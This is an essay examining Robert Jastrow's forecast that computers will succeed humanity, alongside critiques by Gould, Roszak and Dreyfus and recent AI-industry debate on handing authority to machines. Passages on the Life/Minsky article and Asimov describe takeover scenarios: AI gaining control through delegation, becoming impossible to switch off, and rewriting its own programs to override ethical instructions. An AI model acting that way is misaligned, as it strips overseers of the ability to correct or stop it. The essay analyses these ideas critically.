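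The older brain is still active beneath the newer one. Jastrow wrote that a tiny electrical stimulus to the hypothalamus, part of the older brain, can produce anger, anxiety or acute fear. It is as if "two mentalities resided in the same body", one ruled by old survival programs and the other by reason.

Jastrow expected that a "still newer and greater brain" would again join the existing one, this time working in concert with the cortex. The resulting form of life would be as superior to man as man is to the ancient forest mammal. The Time essay had forecast only a short partnership between people and computers. But in Jastrow's account of the brain's history, the older part remains when a newer one joins it, so the partnership would last if the next stage followed that pattern.

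Jastrow wrote that the cortex is usually master over the old brain. If a silicon brain becomes the next layer, human reason will be to it roughly what hunger and bad temper are to us, a source of urges that a cleverer layer mostly keeps under control. But the analogy is imperfect. The layers of an animal's brain share one body and live or die together, so natural selection favors layers that cooperate. A person and a computer are separate, and nothing comparable would hold them together once the computer could manage without the person.

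The Kirkus reviewer of *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) took symbiosis to be the book's main prediction. According to the review, human and machine brains would together seek contact with older and wiser civilizations that had already achieved such a union. In the Time essay, Jastrow had simply expected a message to arrive from neighboring civilizations.

The reviewer called all this "baroque conjecture" and complained that Jastrow, like the astronomer Carl Sagan, had drawn selectively on the research on brains and fossils. The reviewer also said that Jastrow had stated as fact many points that specialists still disputed, and had even blurred David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on vision, which had just won a Nobel Prize. The reviewer praised Jastrow's gift for condensing a subject and making readers feel its importance, but wished for "more facts and less fancy".

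The complaint about vision seems fair. Jastrow says that some cells pool the output of several hundred retinal cells and turn it into "a small, circular patch of light". Cells in the visual system respond to light falling on a small, roughly circular patch of the retina, rather than forming light themselves.

A slip like this doesn't weaken the forecast about computers, but the reviewer's doubts about the layered brain are more serious. Jastrow's prediction of a new brain on top of the cortex depends on evolution having added the earlier layers one after another. Neuroscientists have since largely rejected that account, because fish and reptiles have counterparts to structures once thought to be new in mammals.

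### Moving into the machine

Mind transfer, or moving the contents of a human mind into a computer, appears in *The Enchanted Loom* but not in the Time essay. The historian Theodore Roszak, a longtime critic of enthusiasm about computers, quoted the main passage in *From Satori to Silicon Valley* (2000). In the passage as he quotes it, Jastrow imagined that "a bold scientist" would one day read out everything in his own mind and move it into a computer. Jastrow reasoned that the scientist would then live in the machine, because mind is "the essence of being". Such a being could live forever, and Jastrow thought it must be the mature form of intelligent life in the universe.

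Parts of this were familiar by 1981. In Time, Jastrow had looked down on brains "housed in fragile shells of bone" and had written about beings on older planets who passed through our stage long ago. In Penthouse he had called silicon life "essentially immortal", but he wrote about that immortality as something machines had, while in the book a human could have it too. Arthur C. Clarke had already described a similar idea in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which ancient beings moved first their brains and then only their thoughts into machines.

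Mind transfer repairs a weak point in the essay, the claim that manufactured machines would arise out of man, because a machine that receives a human mind does come out of humanity. But that successor would differ from the one in Penthouse, which had no human emotions. A scientist who moved into a computer would presumably bring along memories and emotions, and if the transfer left these out, it is doubtful that the scientist had moved at all.

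Another problem with Jastrow's argument is the word "transfer", because copying information leaves the original in place. If a machine read the contents of the scientist's mind without harming the brain, the scientist would still be alive and mortal, and the computer would hold someone with the same memories. The claim that mind is the essence of being doesn't settle which of the two is the scientist. One could answer that this question matters less than it seems. The British philosopher Derek Parfit had argued in 1971 that what we care about in survival can hold between one person and two later ones. In the passage Roszak quoted, Jastrow took it for granted that the scientist would move into the computer.

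The technical side is no easier. Jastrow himself had credited much of the brain's power to the connections between its cells, so tapping the contents of a mind would probably require recording those connections as well as a list of facts.

Roszak was more interested in why anyone would want this. He called it high-tech Manicheanism, after an ancient religion that set spirit against matter, and traced the wish to free pure reason from the body back through Descartes to Plato and Pythagoras. In his view, Jastrow had pushed "I think, therefore I am" so far that a person is only a thinking brain, and anything that simulates the thinking preserves the person. A suspicious motive doesn't make Jastrow wrong, but his own chapters on the old brain help Roszak's case. In them he attributed parental feeling, "source of some of the finest human emotion", to structures more than 100 million years old,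 so a mind of pure reason would lack a good part of what the book describes as human.

Roszak was suspicious of the phrase "computer generations" too. He argued that once biologists began treating DNA as a form of data processing, people could also start to see the computer as an emerging form of life. Counting computers in generations makes them sound like a family, which makes it easier to imagine them as a rival species. Jastrow's unit works well enough for measuring hardware, but it doesn't support the idea that computers evolve as animals do, because engineers build in whatever each generation takes from the last.

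### Time's later essay

A few years after Jastrow's essay, Time published *The Mind in the Machine*, which had nearly the opposite message. It argued that a computer "cannot possess the full range of human intelligence" and that people should stop worrying about the contest with computers and ask what the machines can teach us about our own minds. The essay opens with a factory robot that had crushed a man to death in Japan "last year". This was probably the accident that killed Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in July 1981, which would date the essay to 1982.

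Time's essayist argued mainly that a computer cannot have desires. Computers helped at practically every stage of the 1969 moon landing, the essayist wrote, but men got to the moon because they wanted to go there. Jastrow's example of Samuel's checkers program doesn't fully answer this argument, because Samuel chose the program's goal. The moon landing example is also limited, since it shows only that the Apollo computers wanted nothing, which nobody disputed, and leaves open what a later machine might want.

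Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher whom the essayist quoted, had a better argument. He held that moods, bodily skills and people's long-range understanding of themselves are bound up with all their other thinking, so nobody can extract a set of explicit beliefs and substitute it for the whole. This is a serious objection to programs made of written facts and rules, and to Jastrow's 1977 plan for tutors who would fill a machine's memory with knowledge. It is weaker against machines that learn from examples, because nobody has to write the beliefs down.

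The Time essayist next supposed that someone did replicate the whole mind in steel and plastic. He or she argued that people would still have the advantage, because they always want more and can sense what they don't know, whereas "a machine is an answer, and we are a question". This contradicts the supposition, since a replica of the whole mind would also want more and sense what it didn't know.

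The essayist also asked whether anyone but "a handful of zealots and hysterics" seriously believed that machines imperiled the human mind. About four years earlier, Time had published Jastrow's essay. Jastrow, a NASA director, expected machines to surpass the human mind, though he would not have called that a peril.

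## Does it follow that silicon machines will succeed us?

Jastrow presented silicon life as the next step in a very old pattern. He squeezed the argument into a few sentences in Time, but his 1977 article gives more of the reasoning. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Intelligence has risen steadily in the higher animals for many millions of years.
2. The human brain has stopped growing, so our own evolution is nearly finished.
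3. The rise of intelligence will continue anyway.
4. Computers are its likeliest carriers, because their intelligence is growing quickly with no limit in sight.

Jastrow concluded that a more intelligent species will succeed us, and that it will probably be made of silicon.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the People's Computer Company excerpt, Jastrow gave two reasons for it. He thought no trait has greater survival value than intelligence, by which he meant a flexible and innovative response to changing conditions. He also found it unlikely that a trend lasting millions of years would stop suddenly at the level we call human. The second reason is better. Nobody has found a law of nature that limits intelligence to just above the human level, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if there were one. But this shows only that something more intelligent is possible, not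 that anything will produce it.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with his second premise, because if intelligence is so valuable, the brain should have kept growing. Jastrow blamed the fixed size of the cranium, but by his own account the brain had just been through half a million years of "explosive growth", and the cranium must have grown with it. A likelier explanation is that big brains have drawbacks. Ours uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, and a baby's large head makes birth dangerous. Natural selection favors a bigger brain only when the benefits outweigh such drawbacks, which is a much weaker tendency than the one Jastrow needed.

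### Has the brain stopped growing?

Jastrow was roughly right about the brain's size. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, found that people living 300,000 years ago already had brains within today's range of sizes. Brain shape kept changing, and became as round as ours only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Jastrow allowed for something like this when he wrote that the brain's organization may have improved.

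Some researchers think the brain has even shrunk. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalyzed the data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* and found no decrease, though they didn't report growth either.

Still, "no growth for 100,000 years" is weak evidence for "a nearly finished chapter". Jastrow gave the new species a million years to evolve, and human brains could start growing again in that time after a pause only a tenth as long.

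### Gould's objections

Gould spent most of his review in The New York Review of Books attacking this evolutionary argument, which *The Enchanted Loom* repeats. His first objection was that we could learn nothing about industry from even a real trend in biology. Living things evolve through physical descent, as errors in reproduction produce variation and natural selection acts on it. "Computers do not breed," he wrote, so there is no reason to expect machines to follow whatever direction this process gives to living things.

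Computer designs arguably have something like descent, since engineers copy last year's design, change parts of it, and abandon the versions that sell badly. But this gives Jastrow's argument less support than it seems to, because buyers do the selecting, and they select for machines that are useful to them. That makes computers more like cattle or wheat, which nobody expects to succeed us, than like a wild species.

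Gould's second objection, which he thought more important, was that there is no such trend. Most multicellular animals are insects, which have been very successful without getting any cleverer. Each human gut holds more *E. coli* bacteria than there are people on earth. Gould argued that life is a bush with millions of branches, and that Jastrow had picked out the one that leads to us and called it the direction of the whole. The branches leading to aardvarks and anchovies are just as long. Darwin, too, had denied any innate tendency to progress.

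Gould also did not see steady progress in our own lineage. For five-sixths of life's history there were only bacteria and blue-green algae, which looked much the same at the end of that period as at the beginning. Jastrow had called this "some three billion years of invisible progress". He had also written that the monkey's story was complete while the ape's continued. Gould replied that monkeys are the most successful primates, with more than a hundred species to the apes' five or so, and that the talapoin monkey has a bigger brain for its body size than any ape. In Gould's view, our lineage got here through accidents and long periods of stability, and if the dinosaurs had survived, tyrannosaurs might now be praising sharp teeth as the measure of progress.

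He also made a point about body size that matters for intelligence. Animals often evolve to be larger over time, but he cited work showing that random change could produce this pattern if the ancestors were small and most of the available room was at larger sizes. If a thousand lineages start at zero and each repeatedly moves one step up or down at random, but none can go below zero, then after 100 moves the average lineage is about 8 steps up and the leader is more than 30 steps up. A descendant of the leader would look back and see an inevitable trend, although nothing except the floor favors going up.

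Jastrow could accept the toy model, because he only needs the record to keep rising, and in the model it does. But it rises slowly (doubling the leader's height takes about four times as many steps), and the next leader doesn't have to descend from the present one. The model is therefore a poor basis for saying that a new species will arise out of man.

Newer evidence about the human family is more favorable to Jastrow. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mostly by gradual increases within species rather than in jumps between them, so the growth may have been smoother than Gould thought. But the human family is still only one small branch of life, and by Jastrow's own second premise, brain growth there has stopped.

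Gould also suspected "a theological bottom line". Jastrow had asked in the book whether a history with such a clear direction could be undirected, and had described Darwin's theory as a claim that chance alone made man. Gould pointed out that chance supplies only the mutations, while natural selection preserves the useful ones. His suspicion about Jastrow's motive doesn't count against the forecast, but his correction weakens it somewhat, because selection can produce complicated animals without a guide or a goal, by fitting them to local conditions.

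### What is left without the fossils

Gould still accepted much of the forecast. He found the part about computers "provocative and conceivably correct in outline". He agreed that wit and insight might need only a vast increase in the number and connectivity of circuits, and he noted that a steady increase can produce a sudden change of state. For example, water at 50 degrees Centigrade isn't half boiling. But he rejected the continuity, preferring to call the arrival of silicon intelligence "a true discontinuity" in the earth's history, and he half jokingly called silicon chips "the agents of our future irrelevance".

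Jastrow could easily reply by basing his forecast on the growth of machines alone, without the argument from the history of life. Hardware has grown faster than he expected, and nothing in Gould's review counts against that. The 1977 article also argues that the growth would continue because people will need intelligent machines to manage a complex world. This economic argument is better than the one from the history of life.

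But this reply makes the forecast conditional. Natural selection happens without anyone choosing it, whereas somebody has to pay for every new computer, so silicon machines will succeed us only if people go on building them. The reply also casts doubt on the older civilizations in the Time essay. Jastrow inferred that life on older planets "must long since have passed through" our stage, but without a general trend toward intelligence, those planets may hold nothing but bacteria. He would also have to give up the million-year figure, which would help his case because the figure never fitted the rest of his forecast.

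The largest loss is the word "successor". A growth curve for machines can show at most that they will become more capable than people.

### Surpassing, controlling and replacing

Jastrow treated three claims as one: machines will surpass us, they will take control, and they will replace us. The claims are easy to confuse in his example of *Homo erectus*, which our species surpassed and which is now extinct. But these outcomes don't always happen together. Humans surpassed monkeys long ago and monkeys still exist, although many species now survive only where people leave them room. A government could give control of its missiles to a crude automatic system that is worse than a person at everything except speed, so machines could take control without surpassing us. People could also die out for reasons unrelated to machines and leave some machines behind.

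Jastrow argued from the growth of computer power that machines will surpass us, but he offered almost no argument that they will take control. He wrote in Time that "We are still in control, but" and went on to say how fast computers were improving. The "still" implies that control will pass to whichever side is more intelligent. For that to happen, the machines must also have goals that conflict with ours, or instructions that have the same effect. They must have access to things that matter, such as money, weapons or power stations, and people must be unable or unwilling to switch them off. Jastrow's one relevant remark, that programmers can install useful drives, counts against this, since a programmer who can install a drive can presumably leave one out.

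To replace us, machines must also escape the dependence on people that Kemeny's symbiosis describes, and then something must happen to the people. They could be killed, stop having children, move into machines, or live on in large numbers without mattering much. These are very different futures, and Jastrow did not choose any of them in the essay.

### Asimov's better mechanism

Isaac Asimov had already supplied one of the missing pieces in "And It Will Serve Us Right", an article that Psychology Today published in April 1969 and People's Computer Company reprinted in 1978, directly before Jastrow's essay. Asimov, a science-fiction writer and biochemist, thought that people fear robots as fathers fear sons who may surpass them. In Greek myth, the sea-nymph Thetis was fated to bear a son mightier than his father, so Zeus made her marry a mortal. Asimov's own father, a candy-store keeper, was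 delighted to have a son who outdid him.

Asimov saw the key problem as designing a computer that can design another one slightly more complex than itself. The second computer would be better at designing, so it would produce a third, and machines would soon "rise out of sight". He thought this chain reaction might begin long before any computer was as complex as a brain, perhaps as early as the next year. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described the same "explosion" in 1959, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts. In 1962 Good guessed that it would come in 1978, the year of Jastrow's essay.

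Asimov's argument improves on Jastrow's tenfold rule because it explains why progress might speed up and why it wouldn't need human designers forever. But it isn't enough for each computer to design one that is "slightly more complex", because the gains could shrink. Suppose the first computer has a complexity of 100 and its successors add 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Complexity keeps rising but never reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10% more complex than the last, complexity grows tenfold in 25 designs. Whether the chain reaction produces far more complex machines depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and Asimov had no evidence about that.

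Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026 and speed up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This partly closes the loop that Asimov described, although writing most of the code isn't the same as designing the next model.

Asimov welcomed the replacement of humans, whereas Jastrow avoided saying whether it would be good. Asimov wrote that fish, reptiles and mammals had each "taken over" in turn, and that humans could now guide evolution and design their successor. He expected seven billion people by 2010 (almost exactly right), along with pollution and the threat of nuclear war, and concluded that no species had ever deserved replacement more. Gould's objection applies to the first argument, because past takeovers don't make the next one right or even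 likely. The second is a criticism of humans and doesn't show that machines would be better. Computers don't need clean air or living rivers, so it's not obvious that they would take better care of the planet. Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, might help to keep the successor kind, but he imagined them for robots that serve people.

### What Jastrow cut from Minsky

The Minsky quotation that ends Jastrow's 1977 article combines two separate passages from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach's 1970 Life report on a robot in California. The forecast about genius appears early in the report, and the line about pets comes several pages later, at the end of a passage about control. "Once the computers got control," Minsky says there, "we might never get it back." He says people would then survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck as pets.

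Jastrow joined the two quotations with "And after that?" and left out the sentence about control, though he may have taken them from an intermediate source that had already cut it. Without that sentence, the passage goes straight from a very intelligent machine to people as pets.

Life argued for that step by describing people gradually delegating the economy, military planning and diplomacy to computers for efficiency and speed. The machines would gain power without seizing it, and people would then be unable to take it back. Switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defense would be "like cutting off its food supply", and rivals would take advantage. A machine that can write its own programs might also, without malice, write one that overrides its ethical instructions.

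It isn't clear how much of this Minsky disowned. According to the accounts that Muehlhauser collected, he wrote a long rebuttal of the article, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the forecast that gave a timescale "made up", but none of the accounts mentions the pets. The article has other errors (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald"), and one of the robot's builders said that the reporter described demonstrations that never took place. So the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970, though that doesn't affect whether the argument about dependence is sound.

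### Should people hand over control?

AI companies are now having a similar argument, though nothing shows that Jastrow's essay influenced it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it's hard to justify driving yourself, and that the same reasoning would apply to medicine or disaster prevention. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have publicly rejected any such handover.

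The car example is persuasive because everybody agrees that a good drive is one that gets people there alive. No equivalent of accident statistics could show that a machine governs better, because people disagree about what a good society is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar distinction in his reply. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he separated AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a drug, and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will. Axios stood by its report.

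Amodei's distinction is sound for any single task but less secure for thousands of them together, which was the point of the Life article. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could then keep all their formal powers without knowing what they were deciding.

Some researchers expect full succession. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, argued in a podcast interview in September 2025 that it is inevitable. He reasoned that no authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. This argument is much tighter than Jastrow's and doesn't rely on the fossil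 record. The last step is the doubtful one, because the cleverest people are rarely the most powerful. The link between intelligence and power is stronger between species, but a species pursues its own ends, whereas a machine that reliably works for somebody else gains power for its owner. Sutton also counted augmented humans among the possible successors, so even he did not conclude that a silicon species must succeed us.

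Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks too many of his colleagues have accepted the conclusion without examining it. In a lecture at Harvard, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people in the industry hold this view because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

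Rejecting the intuition is easier than saying what to do instead. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also opposes a handover, but he finds the proposed alternatives either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent machines. Jastrow never considered that option because he treated the growth of computer intelligence as part of natural history, which people don't get to decide.
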